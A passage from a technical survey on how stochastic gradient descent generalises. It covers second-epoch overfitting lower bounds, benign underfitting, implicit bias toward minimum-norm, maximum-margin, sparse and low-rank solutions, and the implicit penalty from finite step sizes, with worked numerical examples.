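Bassily and colleagues also proved that SGD can be this unstable. Their example uses the loss max(0, w₁, …, w_d), which has a kink at the starting point, w = 0. If the training set contains only this loss, SGD can stay at 0, but one unusual example can make every coordinate slightly positive. Each later step then subtracts η from the largest coordinate, which makes it negative, and the next step moves on to another coordinate. These steps are perpendicular, so after T of them the parameters are η√T away from where they would otherwise have been. The construction needs about as many parameters as steps, or 1/η² if that is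 smaller.

These endpoints all do equally well on new data. In *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) used the instability to make gradient descent on the full training set overfit. They combined it with a loss in which each example switches on a random half of the coordinates and adds a penalty of w(k)² for each coordinate k that is on. With enough coordinates, some are off in every training example. Moving along them adds no penalty on the training set, but it does on half of all new examples. A term with kinks drives gradient descent along these coordinates.

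In this problem, the excess risk after T steps of gradient descent with step size η is at least of order η√T + 1/(ηT), capped at a constant. The best step size makes this bound about T^(−1/4), so gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to reach an excess risk of ε. SGD needs only on the order of 1/ε² steps, in a single pass. Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.01 that is 100 million passes over the training set for gradient descent and 10,000 single-example steps for SGD. Adding a ridge penalty does not reduce the worst-case number of gradient descent steps.

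The original construction needs more than 2ⁿ parameters for n training examples, which is unrealistically many for any practical training set. Schliserman, Sherman and Koren reduced the number to order n² in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, and Livni later reduced it to order n.

### Overfitting in the second epoch

Gradient descent can overfit here because even its first step uses the whole training set. SGD has seen the whole training set only at the end of the first epoch. Vansover-Hager and colleagues showed that this delay is its only protection in the worst case. For convex Lipschitz losses on a ball of radius 1, they constructed problems in which the excess risk after two or more epochs is, with probability at least 1/2, at least of order

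η√T + 1/(ηT),

again up to a constant limit. The result holds for any shuffling of the examples. It also holds if one averages the parameters over the last part of the run. A standard stability argument gives an upper bound with the same two terms plus ηT/n, which is no larger than η√T for up to n epochs. The rate is therefore the true worst case.

With step size η = 1/√n, the excess risk after one epoch is of order 1/√n, the best possible rate. After two epochs, η√T = √2, so the excess risk can be a constant however large n is. The table shows the rates for n = 50,000, with constants set to 1 and the excess risk capped at 1. The first row uses the one-pass guarantee, of order η + 1/(ηn).

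| Epochs | Rate at η = 0.0045 | Best step size | Rate at best step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.0045 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.00018 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.000009 | 0.04 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.00000009 | 0.009 |

Even with the best step size for each row, a second epoch makes the worst case more than ten times as bad. More epochs with smaller steps slowly undo this, but it takes about n epochs to return to the single-pass rate.

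The construction includes a direction that SGD can overfit to and a way for SGD to find it. Each example is a random half of a collection of more than 2ⁿ vectors that point in clearly different directions. The loss on an example is high if w points towards one of the vectors in that example. Any given vector is missing from all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so with more than 2ⁿ vectors there is a good chance that at least one, u₀, is missing from all of them. Moving w towards u₀ therefore does not raise the training loss, but it raises the loss on the half of new examples that contain u₀.

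This part of the loss alone would leave SGD at its starting point. Vansover-Hager and colleagues add another convex term whose kinks allow tiny differences in w to determine the direction of the next step. During the first epoch, each step makes a tiny change to w that records the current example. By the end of the epoch, w encodes the entire training set. The loss is designed so that its gradient at such a point moves SGD towards u₀ in the second epoch.

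The classical one-pass guarantee rules out this kind of overfitting before the end of the first epoch. Halfway through that epoch, for example, w contains a record of only half the examples, and a vector missing from those will almost certainly appear in one of the others. How fast the overfitting can develop during the second epoch is unknown, because the lower bound applies only from the end of that epoch.

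The construction uses 512n + 1 parameters, or about 26 million for n = 50,000 examples, which is not extreme. However, the proved harm is tiny. For 34 epochs or more, the proof gives an explicit constant, and the guaranteed increase in population risk is at most about 0.00004. By comparison, the one-pass guarantee for a loss with the same Lipschitz constant, 4, allows an excess risk of 0.018 with 50,000 examples and falls below 0.00004 only with about nine billion. The theorem describes how the error scales with n, and it does not prove a noticeable loss of accuracy on a dataset of ordinary size.

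### Benign underfitting

In the first epoch on these problems, SGD can do well on new data even though its generalisation gap is large. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) constructed convex problems in which one pass with η = 1/√n gives an excess risk of order 1/√n, but a training loss that exceeds the test loss by a constant.

In this construction, the loss penalises w along the coordinates that an example switches on, and each coordinate is rarely on. With enough coordinates, some happen to be on in every example so far. The loss encodes which ones these are and makes SGD move along one of them, which raises the loss on the examples already used. Later examples, like new examples from the same distribution, almost never have this coordinate on, so they do not push w back. By the end of the epoch, the total movement is about η√n, which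 is 1 for the usual step size. The average training loss is of the same order, while the population risk stays close to zero.

The generalisation gap on this problem is large, and an algorithm's on-average stability equals its generalisation gap, so SGD is not stable here in any sense. For the same reason, no other method that bounds the absolute size of the gap can explain why SGD does well. It does well in the first pass because each new example is independent of the current parameters, a fact the one-pass analysis uses directly. From the second epoch on, that independence is gone, and stability bounds give the correct worst-case rate for losses with kinks.

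In the convex problems that Koren and colleagues study, one pass with η = 1/√n leaves the test loss at most order 1/√n above the training loss. The large gap has the opposite sign and comes entirely from poor fit to the training set. If the loss is strongly convex with constant γ but has kinks, steps of 1/(γt) can still leave a gap of order 1/(γ√n). Ignoring constants, this is 0.45 for γ = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, compared with 0.002 under the 1/(γn) rate for smooth losses.

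Sampling with replacement behaves differently. Koren and colleagues proved that after n random draws from a training set of n examples, a suitable average of the parameters has an excess risk of at most 10DL/√n, where D is the diameter of the allowed region. Most early draws are examples that SGD has not used before, so the one-pass argument still largely applies. The generalisation gap is also small, even though SGD with replacement can be very unstable. Random draws need about n log n steps to cover the whole training set. Vansover-Hager and colleagues proved their overfitting result for sampling with replacement from 2n log n steps on, which is about 22 epochs with 50,000 examples.

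### From constructed problems to ordinary data

For some problems with a convex Lipschitz loss on a bounded region, a second epoch at η = 1/√n does harm. A theorem that assumes only these conditions therefore cannot guarantee that a second epoch at this step size is safe. Any explanation of why long training usually works must rely on a further property, such as the smoothness of the loss, an exact fit or the structure of the data.

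The examples are little evidence of how often such overfitting happens, because the loss and the distribution are chosen to suit a particular n, T and η. The loss also has to make the parameters record the training set in a readable form. Networks of rectified linear units do have kinks, but their loss is not designed to search that record for a direction missing from the training data. Full-batch training, which can do far worse than SGD on Amir and colleagues' problem, did about as well as SGD in Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments.

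The harm also depends on the number of parameters. If that number stays fixed while n grows, the training loss eventually approximates the population risk for every allowed w, and directions like u₀ disappear. For linear predictors with bounded weights and a Lipschitz loss, the gap between training loss and population risk must be small even with very many parameters. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether extra epochs can do similar harm there.

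Assumptions about the data can remove the growth with T, but the resulting bounds may require other severe conditions. Zhang and colleagues proved an on-average stability bound that does not grow with T for certain linear models, provided the inputs are spread out well enough. The bound allows a ridge penalty as weak as order 1/n⁴, but the step size can be at most proportional to that penalty. With 50,000 examples and the weakest penalty, the step size would be of order 10⁻¹⁹, so SGD would hardly move in any realistic number of epochs.

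In least-squares regression, many epochs can do better than one, the reverse of the worst case. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) considers a strongly convex problem with d parameters, noise variance σ² and a ratio κ of largest to smallest curvature. For large n, the excess risk after one pass over n examples is at least a constant times κσ²d/n under any step-size schedule in the class considered. With a suitable step size and unlimited epochs, the excess risk falls to about σ²d/(2n), which does not depend on κ. For d = 100, σ² = 1 and n = 50,000, that is 0.001. If the curvature is 1,000 times greater in some directions than in others, one pass is too short for SGD to learn the flat directions without adding too much noise in the steep ones, but repeating the data gives it enough steps to learn them while keeping the noise low.

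## Which solution SGD reaches in models that can be solved

Whether extra epochs help depends on which solution SGD converges to. For linear models and a few very simple networks, researchers can work out that solution exactly, and sometimes also how the test loss changes during training.

### The shortest solution in least squares

For a linear model that predicts w·x with the loss (w·x − y)²/2, the gradient on example i is the error w·xᵢ − yᵢ times the input xᵢ. Each SGD step therefore adds a multiple of one training input to w. If w starts at zero, it remains a weighted sum of the training inputs, whatever the order of the examples or the number of epochs.

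Suppose SGD converges to a w that fits every example exactly, and let v be any other exact solution. Both predict yᵢ on xᵢ, so (v − w)·xᵢ = 0 for every i. The difference v − w is therefore perpendicular to all the inputs, and so also to w. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖²,

which makes w the shortest exact solution.

For the single example x = (3, 4) with y = 10, the exact solutions satisfy 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 10. The only multiple of (3, 4) among them is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Other solutions are longer, such as (2, 1) with length 2.24 and (0, 2.5) with length 2.5. With η = 0.01, the first step from zero leads to (0.3, 0.4), and every step removes a quarter of the remaining error.

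The starting point matters because SGD never changes the part of w that is perpendicular to the inputs. From (4, −3), it converges to (5.2, −1.4), which has length 5.4. SGD therefore finds the exact solution closest to where it started, which is the shortest one only if it started at zero.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how well such solutions predict. They used kernel methods, which fit a linear model to a very large set of features computed from each image, and solved for the exact fit with the smallest norm. On MNIST this gave a test error of 1.2%, and adding a penalty did not improve it. Applying a wavelet transform to the images beforehand halved the error to 0.6%, but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. They concluded that small norm is only a very small part of the explanation. Because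 the two solutions use different features, the comparison does not show that a solution with a larger norm would have done better on the same features.

The shortest solution can also be a poor choice. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study regression with one informative coordinate of variance 100 and d uninformative coordinates of variance 1 each. Always predicting zero gives a test error of 1. For d = 50,000 and 500 examples, the shortest exact solution gives the informative coordinate only half the weight it should have, and its test error is 0.25. The best weighted sum of the inputs reaches the same error with about 15 examples, but to do so it has to predict about 26 on training examples whose label is 1.

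One pass of SGD with a large step size comes within a logarithmic factor of this best predictor. Over most of the range where this works, the step size would be too large for stable training on repeated examples. The training inputs in this model are idealised, with exactly perpendicular uninformative parts. The labels have no noise, so the result arises because fitting the training set exactly is the wrong goal until there is much more data.

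### Stopping early

SGD does not have to run until it fits the data, and stopping early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. Along a direction in which the training loss has curvature λ, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the best fit by 1 − ηλ. After T steps from zero, it has covered the fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)^T ≈ 1 − e^(−ληT)

of the distance. A ridge penalty of weight μ stops at the fraction λ/(λ + μ). Both methods fit steep directions almost completely and leave flat ones close to zero. They agree best overall if μ is about 1/(ηT), so training for twice as long is like halving the penalty. The table compares them for ηT = 10 and μ = 0.1.

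| Curvature λ | Fraction fitted by early stopping | Fraction fitted by ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With this choice of μ, the two fractions never differ by more than about 0.2.

The same fractions determine the generalisation gap. Suppose each label is w*·x plus independent noise of variance σ², and SGD starts at zero and picks examples at random with replacement. The gap comes from the noise in the training labels, which pulls each prediction towards its own label. If the test set has the same inputs but new noise, the expected gap is exactly

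(σ²/n) Σⱼ [1 − (1 − ηλⱼ)^T],

where the λⱼ are the curvatures of the training loss.

Early in training, each bracket is about ηλⱼT, so the gap after K epochs is about ησ²K Σλⱼ, which is proportional to K and does not depend on n. The stability bound for convex losses, 2L²ηK, has the same form, with 2L² in place of σ²Σλⱼ, the average squared length of the gradients at w*. The bound therefore describes the start of training well, apart from its constant. Later, each bracket levels off at 1 and the gap stops growing, but the bound continues to rise.

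This example uses 50,000 training examples, σ² = 1, η = 0.1 and 100 parameters, with curvature 0.1 in ten directions and 0.00001 in the other 90. The last column uses L = 1, which is generously low because the squared loss has gradients larger than 1 wherever the errors are large.

| Epochs | Exact gap | Stability bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 20 |
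| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 200 |

Even if the strongly convex bound applied with γ = 0.00001, it would level off at 4, which is 2,000 times the true limit.

The gap can still be large when it levels off. Its limit is σ²/n times the number of curved directions. If the model has enough parameters to fit any labels, there are n such directions and the gap rises to σ², because the model fits all the noise.

### Separable data and the maximum margin

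If a linear classifier gets every training example right, making its weight vector w longer always lowers the logistic loss, so training has no finite endpoint. The predicted class depends only on the direction of w, so the question is which direction w approaches.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. We simplify the formulas by multiplying each input by its label, so that a correct prediction means w·xᵢ > 0. The maximum-margin vector ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example.

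The argument depends on the tail of the loss. For confidently correct predictions, logistic loss is close to exp(−w·x), so the negative gradient is approximately

Σ exp(−w·xᵢ) xᵢ.

As w grows, the terms with the smallest w·xᵢ shrink most slowly. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, have any noticeable effect. The direction of w thus becomes a weighted sum of support vectors with nonnegative weights, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution.

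In one dimension with x = 1, very small steps give dw/dt = e^(−w), so w grows like log t. In general, Soudry and colleagues obtain

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

and the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. Dividing by the length of w shows that its direction approaches that of ŵ at the rate 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. To halve the remaining error in the direction, training has to run for roughly the square of the number of steps so far.

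With exponential loss and very small steps, an example with two inputs, (2, 0) and (0, 1), has the exact solution w = (½ log(1 + 4t), log(1 + t)) at training time t. The maximum-margin vector is (0.5, 1). The ratio w₁/w₂ determines the classifier.

| Training time t | Training loss | w₁/w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000012 | 0.55 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.53 |
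| limit | 0 | 0.50 |

The classifier makes no training errors at any time after the start. Yet it puts the new input (1, −0.57) in the positive class at t = 1,000 and in the negative class at t = 1,000,000. Training continues to change the classifier after the training error reaches zero, but more and more slowly.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Srebro and Soudry, 2018) extends the result to SGD with a small enough constant step size, sampling with or without replacement. The step size does not need to shrink here because every example's gradient goes to zero, and so the sampling noise does too. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that full-batch gradient descent keeps the 1/log t rate at any constant step size, even one so large that the loss goes up and down at first.

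Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) report in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, among a large family of losses, those with an exponential tail give the best convergence rate when the step size is fixed. Increasing the step size to compensate for the vanishing gradients improves the rate to log t/√t. After a million steps, ignoring constants, this gives 0.014 instead of 0.072. Losses with heavier tails, such as 1/x, do not generally lead to the maximum margin. The solution also depends on the training method. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam also reached zero training error but did not reach the maximum-margin direction.

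The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that a large margin can explain good generalisation, because standard bounds limit the error of any linear classifier that has one. For inputs of length at most 1, margin b and n training examples, such bounds are of order 1/(b√n), which does not depend on the number of parameters or epochs. With b = 0.1 and n = 50,000, this is about 0.045, ignoring constants. The guarantee is only useful if the data have a large margin.

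The test loss can still grow without limit. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one test example wrong, the loss on that example grows in proportion to the length of w, and therefore like log t. The fraction of mistakes can fall at the same time. Soudry and colleagues observed both effects in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and momentum:

| Epoch | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
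|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

They suggest that the validation error keeps falling because the margin grows slowly. But most of the improvement came while the network was still making training errors, and the validation error fell by only 0.2 percentage points from epoch 400 to epoch 4,000. Their theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, for example when gradient descent trains a single layer and the rectified linear units eventually stop switching on and off.

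### Small starting values and sparse solutions

The simplest models that behave differently from linear regression are linear models in which each weight is a combination of two parameters. A diagonal linear network, for example, predicts β·x with βⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ². It can represent the same functions as an ordinary linear model, but gradient descent finds different ones.

If e is the prediction error, an SGD step multiplies aⱼ by 1 − ηexⱼ and bⱼ by 1 + ηexⱼ. The parameters therefore grow or shrink in proportion to their size. From a small starting value α, the coordinates that help most grow exponentially faster than the others and can fit the data before the rest have moved noticeably. For the earlier example, x = (3, 4) with y = 10, very small steps lead to these solutions:

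| Starting value α | Solution β |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1.17, 1.62) |
| 0.1 | (0.55, 2.09) |
| 0.01 | (0.19, 2.36) |
| 0.001 | (0.06, 2.45) |
| limit as α → 0 | (0, 2.5) |

A large α gives a solution close to the shortest one, (1.2, 1.6). As α shrinks, the solution approaches the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Solutions with a small ℓ1 norm tend to be sparse, meaning most of their weights are zero. Small starting values also slow training, because all the gradients are zero at a = b = 0.

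Gradient noise has a similar effect to a smaller α. One SGD step multiplies the product aⱼbⱼ by

(1 − ηexⱼ)(1 + ηexⱼ) = 1 − η²e²xⱼ².

With infinitely small steps, the product would stay at its initial value, α². Finite steps shrink it, and the solution becomes sparser, as if training had started from a smaller α. If ηexⱼ has size 0.1 at every step, the product halves in about 69 steps. Full-batch steps shrink it less, because gradients from different examples partly cancel before they are squared. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent identity for weights of the form uv.

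Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, calculated the total effect using a continuous-time approximation of SGD. With high probability, SGD converges to the solution that noiseless training would reach from the smaller starting value

α · exp(−2ηhⱼ ∫ training loss dt),

where hⱼ is the average of xⱼ² over the training set. Once the integral reaches 1.15/(ηhⱼ), the effective starting value is ten times smaller. In their experiment with 40 examples and 100 inputs, only five of which mattered, SGD had a lower validation loss than full-batch gradient descent.

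The longer the training loss stays high, the larger the integral and the sparser the solution. Once the loss is close to zero, the integral hardly grows, so further epochs change almost nothing. Hardt and colleagues advise training fast, but here slow convergence helps if the true rule is sparse. It doesn't help otherwise: if the true weights were (1.2, 1.6), a sparse solution would be worse. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, call it a conjecture that realistic networks similarly tend towards simple solutions.

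### From sparse weights to low rank

Matrix factorisation extends the idea from single weights to matrices. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, such as predicting film ratings from the ones users have already given. The model is a product of matrices, W = W₂W₁, which gradient descent fits to the known entries. A matrix stretches space by different factors in different directions, called its singular values, and its rank is how many of them are nonzero. A low-rank matrix has a simple structure. For example, a matrix of film ratings has low rank if the ratings depend on only a few tastes.

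When a weight w is the product of D equal factors and the steps are very small, its speed of change is proportional to w^(2−2/D). With two factors, a weight of 0.001 moves 1,000 times more slowly than a weight of 1 under the same gradient. With three factors, it moves 10,000 times more slowly. The singular values of a product of matrices behave similarly, so from a small start a few of them can grow while the rest remain close to zero, which biases the product towards low rank. This is consistent with the experiments in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), where the bias was stronger in deeper factorisations.

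Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on a matrix written as a product of two factors finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) among those that fit the data exactly, provided it starts near zero and takes tiny steps. Other researchers proved this in special cases. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) then showed that in other cases, minimising a norm cannot explain which solution gradient descent reaches.

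Their example is a matrix with two rows, (x, 1) and (1, 0), in which only x is unknown. Every common matrix norm, including the nuclear norm, is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. All the exact solutions have rank 2, but they come closer to rank 1 as x grows. At x = 98, the singular values are about 98 and 0.01. A preference for small norms would keep x near zero, while a preference for low rank would push it towards infinity.

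Gradient descent with very small steps never changes the sign of the determinant of W, which is w₁₁w₂₂ − w₁₂w₂₁. Common random starting points have a positive determinant with probability one half, and w₁₁w₂₂ then stays above w₁₂w₂₁. As the loss falls to zero, w₁₂w₂₁ approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so |w₁₁| grows without limit. It is at least 98 when the loss reaches 0.00005. Every norm of W therefore goes to infinity, even though W gets arbitrarily close to a matrix of rank 1.

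The problem also arises when the known entry in the corner is not exactly zero. If it is 0.1, the same argument forces w₁₁ to at least 10 in the limit, and at exactly 10 the matrix has rank 1. But the result does not cover the other half of the starting points. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss converges to zero also covers only two factors that start from a multiple of the identity matrix, although the loss converged to zero more generally in their experiments.

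They suggest that a preference for low rank describes this kind of training better than a preference for a small norm. In their experiments, gradient descent also found low-rank solutions when it factorised tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions). Tensor factorisation corresponds to a certain type of nonlinear network. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) adds theoretical support for this. As with sparsity, the preference only helps if the data have low-rank structure. If the true value of x were 0, gradient descent would fit the other three entries and get x completely wrong.

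### Convex problems that no regulariser explains

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) asked in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* whether SGD must behave as if it were minimising a hidden penalty whenever it generalises. They studied one pass of SGD on convex losses, where the one-pass guarantee already gives a small excess risk.

They first ruled out a single penalty for all problems. Their basic example has two parameters and measures a kind of distance from w to the half-line of points (s, 1) with s ≥ 0:

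f(w) = ½ min over s ≥ 0 of (a² + ab + b²), where (a, b) = w − (s, 1).

All points on the half-line have zero loss, and (0, 1) is the closest to the origin. But the term ab tilts the gradient at the origin, so descent moves to the right as well as upwards. With very small steps, it ends at about (0.19, 1). If the term ab is removed and s may take any value, descent goes straight up to (0, 1). Both points minimise both losses, so a penalty that explained both results would have to have the same value at each. A strongly convex penalty would then be lower at the points between them, which also have zero loss, so it cannot explain both results. With a more general version of this example, Dauber and colleagues ruled out every other reasonable penalty that is the same for all problems.

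A penalty might still depend on the data distribution. To rule out useful penalties of this kind, they built a problem in which each example moves its own small group of parameters to one of two positions at random. All the combinations fit the training data equally well, and their number grows exponentially with the number of examples. SGD in effect chooses among them at random. For any penalty, the set of models that do at least as well as SGD's output on both the penalty and the training loss can be so large that, for some other convex problem, it would contain models that fit the training set perfectly but do worse on new data. A low penalty alone therefore does not guarantee that SGD's output generalises.

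This is a demanding standard, because the penalty must guarantee generalisation for every convex problem, not just the one at hand. The result also needs the number of parameters to grow with the number of examples, because with far fewer parameters any model of bounded length generalises. For 50,000 examples and a step size of 2/√n, the theorem guarantees only about 0.00002 of overfitting, while the one-pass guarantee allows 0.0045.

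SGD is stable in these examples, so stability can explain good generalisation where a hidden penalty cannot. The exact results for least squares and separable data still hold, but they cover only particular combinations of model, loss and starting point.

### How often the data can be repeated

The least-squares results describe where SGD ends up, but practitioners also need to know how many epochs are worthwhile. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* measures the benefit of repeating data by the "effective reuse rate", which is how many times more data a single pass would need to match K epochs on n examples, with the best constant step size in each case. If ten epochs on n examples match one pass over 4n examples, the rate is 4.

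For strongly convex linear regression, the rate is about K as long as K is much smaller than log n, so each repeat is worth nearly as much as new data. For much larger K, it levels off at

(average curvature / smallest curvature) · (log n)/4.

With a curvature ratio of 10, the limit is about 27 for 50,000 examples and 39 for five million. The limit exists because repeating the data reduces the error from incomplete training and from the randomness of SGD, but not the error from noise in the labels. The best step size is roughly proportional to log(nK)/(nK), so the total step length grows only logarithmically with the number of epochs. The analysis therefore does not show that running more epochs at a fixed step size is safe.

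The proof assumes that K grows no faster than n^0.1, which exceeds log n only when n is above about 3 × 10¹⁵. For datasets of ordinary size, the theorem therefore indicates only the form of the relationship, although simulations with 100 parameters showed the same pattern. The log n factor also depends on keeping the step size constant. If the step size shrinks during training, a single pass does better, and the value of repeats is at most on the order of the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature.

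The useful number of repeats can grow much faster than log n when some features are rare. In a second model, each example contains a single feature, and feature frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do. There is no label noise. The reuse rate is again about K at first, but its limit is proportional to a power of n. For the values used in the simulations, the predicted exponent is 2/7, or about 0.286, and the fitted exponent was 0.279. At the predicted exponent, a hundred times more data allows about 3.7 times as many useful repeats. Extra epochs help SGD learn features that appear only a few times in the training set, but not features that never appear. A small language model trained on repeated text also benefited from more epochs when it had more data.

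Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, derived equations for SGD over several epochs in nonlinear models. The labels in these models depend on the input through a few weighted sums, and the training loss need not be convex. The equations become exact as the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion. They track how many times SGD has used each example. When SGD picks examples at random, this count follows a Poisson distribution, so after one epoch SGD has used about 26% of the examples at least twice and others not at all.

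This uneven use matters when the step size is not very small. For least squares, only its mean and variance affect the training and test losses, so the usual approximation of SGD as gradient descent with Gaussian noise gives the right losses. It does not for other loss functions, which is a reason for caution about the approximation that Pesme and colleagues used. In Fan and Wang's simulations, SGD sometimes reached a different local minimum from noiseless gradient descent, with a different test loss, and their equations predicted the difference. Their theorem covers any fixed number of epochs in the limit of large n, but leaves very long training as an open question.

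## How step size and gradient noise steer training towards flat solutions

For most neural networks, nobody can calculate which solution SGD will reach, so researchers look for effects of finite steps and random batches that don't depend on the details of the model. Several of these effects steer training towards flat solutions, around which the training loss rises slowly in every direction. Researchers usually measure flatness by the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix H of second derivatives of the training loss. This is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upwards most.

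### The penalty hidden in a finite step

With infinitely small steps, gradient descent on the full training set follows a smooth path called gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇Rₙ(w). In a time η, the flow moves w to

w − η∇Rₙ + (η²/2)H∇Rₙ + terms of order η³.

The third term arises because the gradient changes along the path. A gradient descent step uses only the gradient at its starting point, so it ends at w − η∇Rₙ, without that term.

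Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a smooth path that does pass through the end of the step. Adding −(η/2)H∇Rₙ to the velocity cancels the unwanted term. Since H∇Rₙ is half the gradient of ‖∇Rₙ‖², the new path is gradient flow on a modified loss,

Rₙ(w) + (η/4)‖∇Rₙ(w)‖².

A finite step therefore acts like a penalty on large gradients. For the loss λw²/2 with ηλ = 0.1, one step multiplies w by 0.9. Ordinary gradient flow multiplies it by 0.9048, and the modified flow, which includes the penalty, multiplies it by 0.9003.

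The theorem covers a single step, for which the error is of order η³ instead of η². Over a fixed total step length, the errors typically add up to order η². Barrett and Dherin also give an upper limit of CR/M on the step size, where M is the largest gradient within a distance R of the starting point and C is a constant. They did not calculate this limit for a network.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't move the minima of the training loss. It does change the path training takes, which can lead to a different solution when there are many. For example, a model that predicts uvx, trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1, has solutions along the curve uv = 1. The sharpness on this curve is u² + v², which is at least 2. The squared gradient is 2(u² + v²) times the loss, so the penalty pushes training towards small u² + v² before it reaches the curve. From (2.8,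 3.5), gradient flow reaches a solution with a sharpness of 4.8, while gradient descent with η = 0.05 reaches one with a sharpness of 4.0.

In Barrett and Dherin's experiments on MNIST, networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. The comparison was made at the moment of highest test accuracy, so it does not show how the networks would have performed after much longer training. Rudoler and colleagues later estimated the strength of the penalty from training paths and again found that stronger penalties were associated with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy.

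### The version for random batches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to SGD with shuffled batches. Suppose an epoch has m batches, with gradients g₁, …, g_m and second-derivative matrices H₁, …, H_m at the starting point. Each step slightly changes the gradients of the batches that follow, so one epoch moves w to

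w − mη∇Rₙ + η² Σ Hⱼgₖ + terms of order (mη)³,

where the sum covers all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. Each batch precedes any other in half of all possible orders. On average, the sum is therefore half the total over all pairs of different batches. Gradient flow over the same time mη gives the same terms, plus (η²/2)Σ Hⱼgⱼ from pairing each batch with itself. SGD lacks these extra terms, so its average path follows gradient flow on

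Rₙ(w) + (η/4) · (1/m) Σ ‖gⱼ(w)‖².

In stochastic gradient descent, the penalty applies to the gradient of each batch. The average squared batch gradient equals the squared full gradient plus the variance between batches, which is roughly proportional to 1/B for batches of B examples. With small batches the variance dominates, so the strength of the penalty depends on η/B, where η is the step size.

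Smith and colleagues tested this by training a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32. Test accuracy was highest at a step size of about 0.016, which was 16 times the step size that gave the best training accuracy. At a step size of 0.002, adding the penalty to the loss explicitly raised test accuracy, most of all when the penalty had the strength that the theory predicts for a step size of 0.016.

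Another experiment replaced each step with 16 smaller steps on the same batch. For the same total step, this leaves the gradient noise almost unchanged but makes the implicit penalty 16 times weaker. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, which suggests that the size of the individual steps matters as well as the noise.

These experiments support the penalty better than the proof does. The proof requires mη to be small, but with 50,000 examples, batches of 32 and η = 0.016, mη is about 24. Smith and colleagues call the assumption "an extreme approximation". The result also describes only the average over all batch orders in one epoch, so, as *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) points out, it does not account for the exact batches a run uses.

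Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, track the spread between runs as well as their average. If runs scatter around w with variance V in a direction of curvature λ, their average loss is λV/2 higher than the loss at w. They found that the average of the runs descends the training loss plus this extra amount, summed over all directions. The extra amount is smaller where the curvature is lower, so scatter from any source pushes training towards flatter regions. Their approximation fails when the distribution of runs is far from Gaussian.

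Not all optimisers are biased towards small gradients. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives a corresponding term for Adam that involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries and typically makes that sum harder to reduce.

### Why training cannot settle in a sharp minimum

Large steps also rule out some solutions completely. As in the stability proof, a gradient step on the loss λw²/2 multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. Repeated steps shrink w only if

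λ < 2/η.

For η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If λ = 19, the factor is −0.9, so w jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer with each step. If λ = 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 100 steps w is almost 14,000 times further from the minimum than when it started. With several parameters, the same condition applies in each direction, so the sharpness must stay below 2/η.

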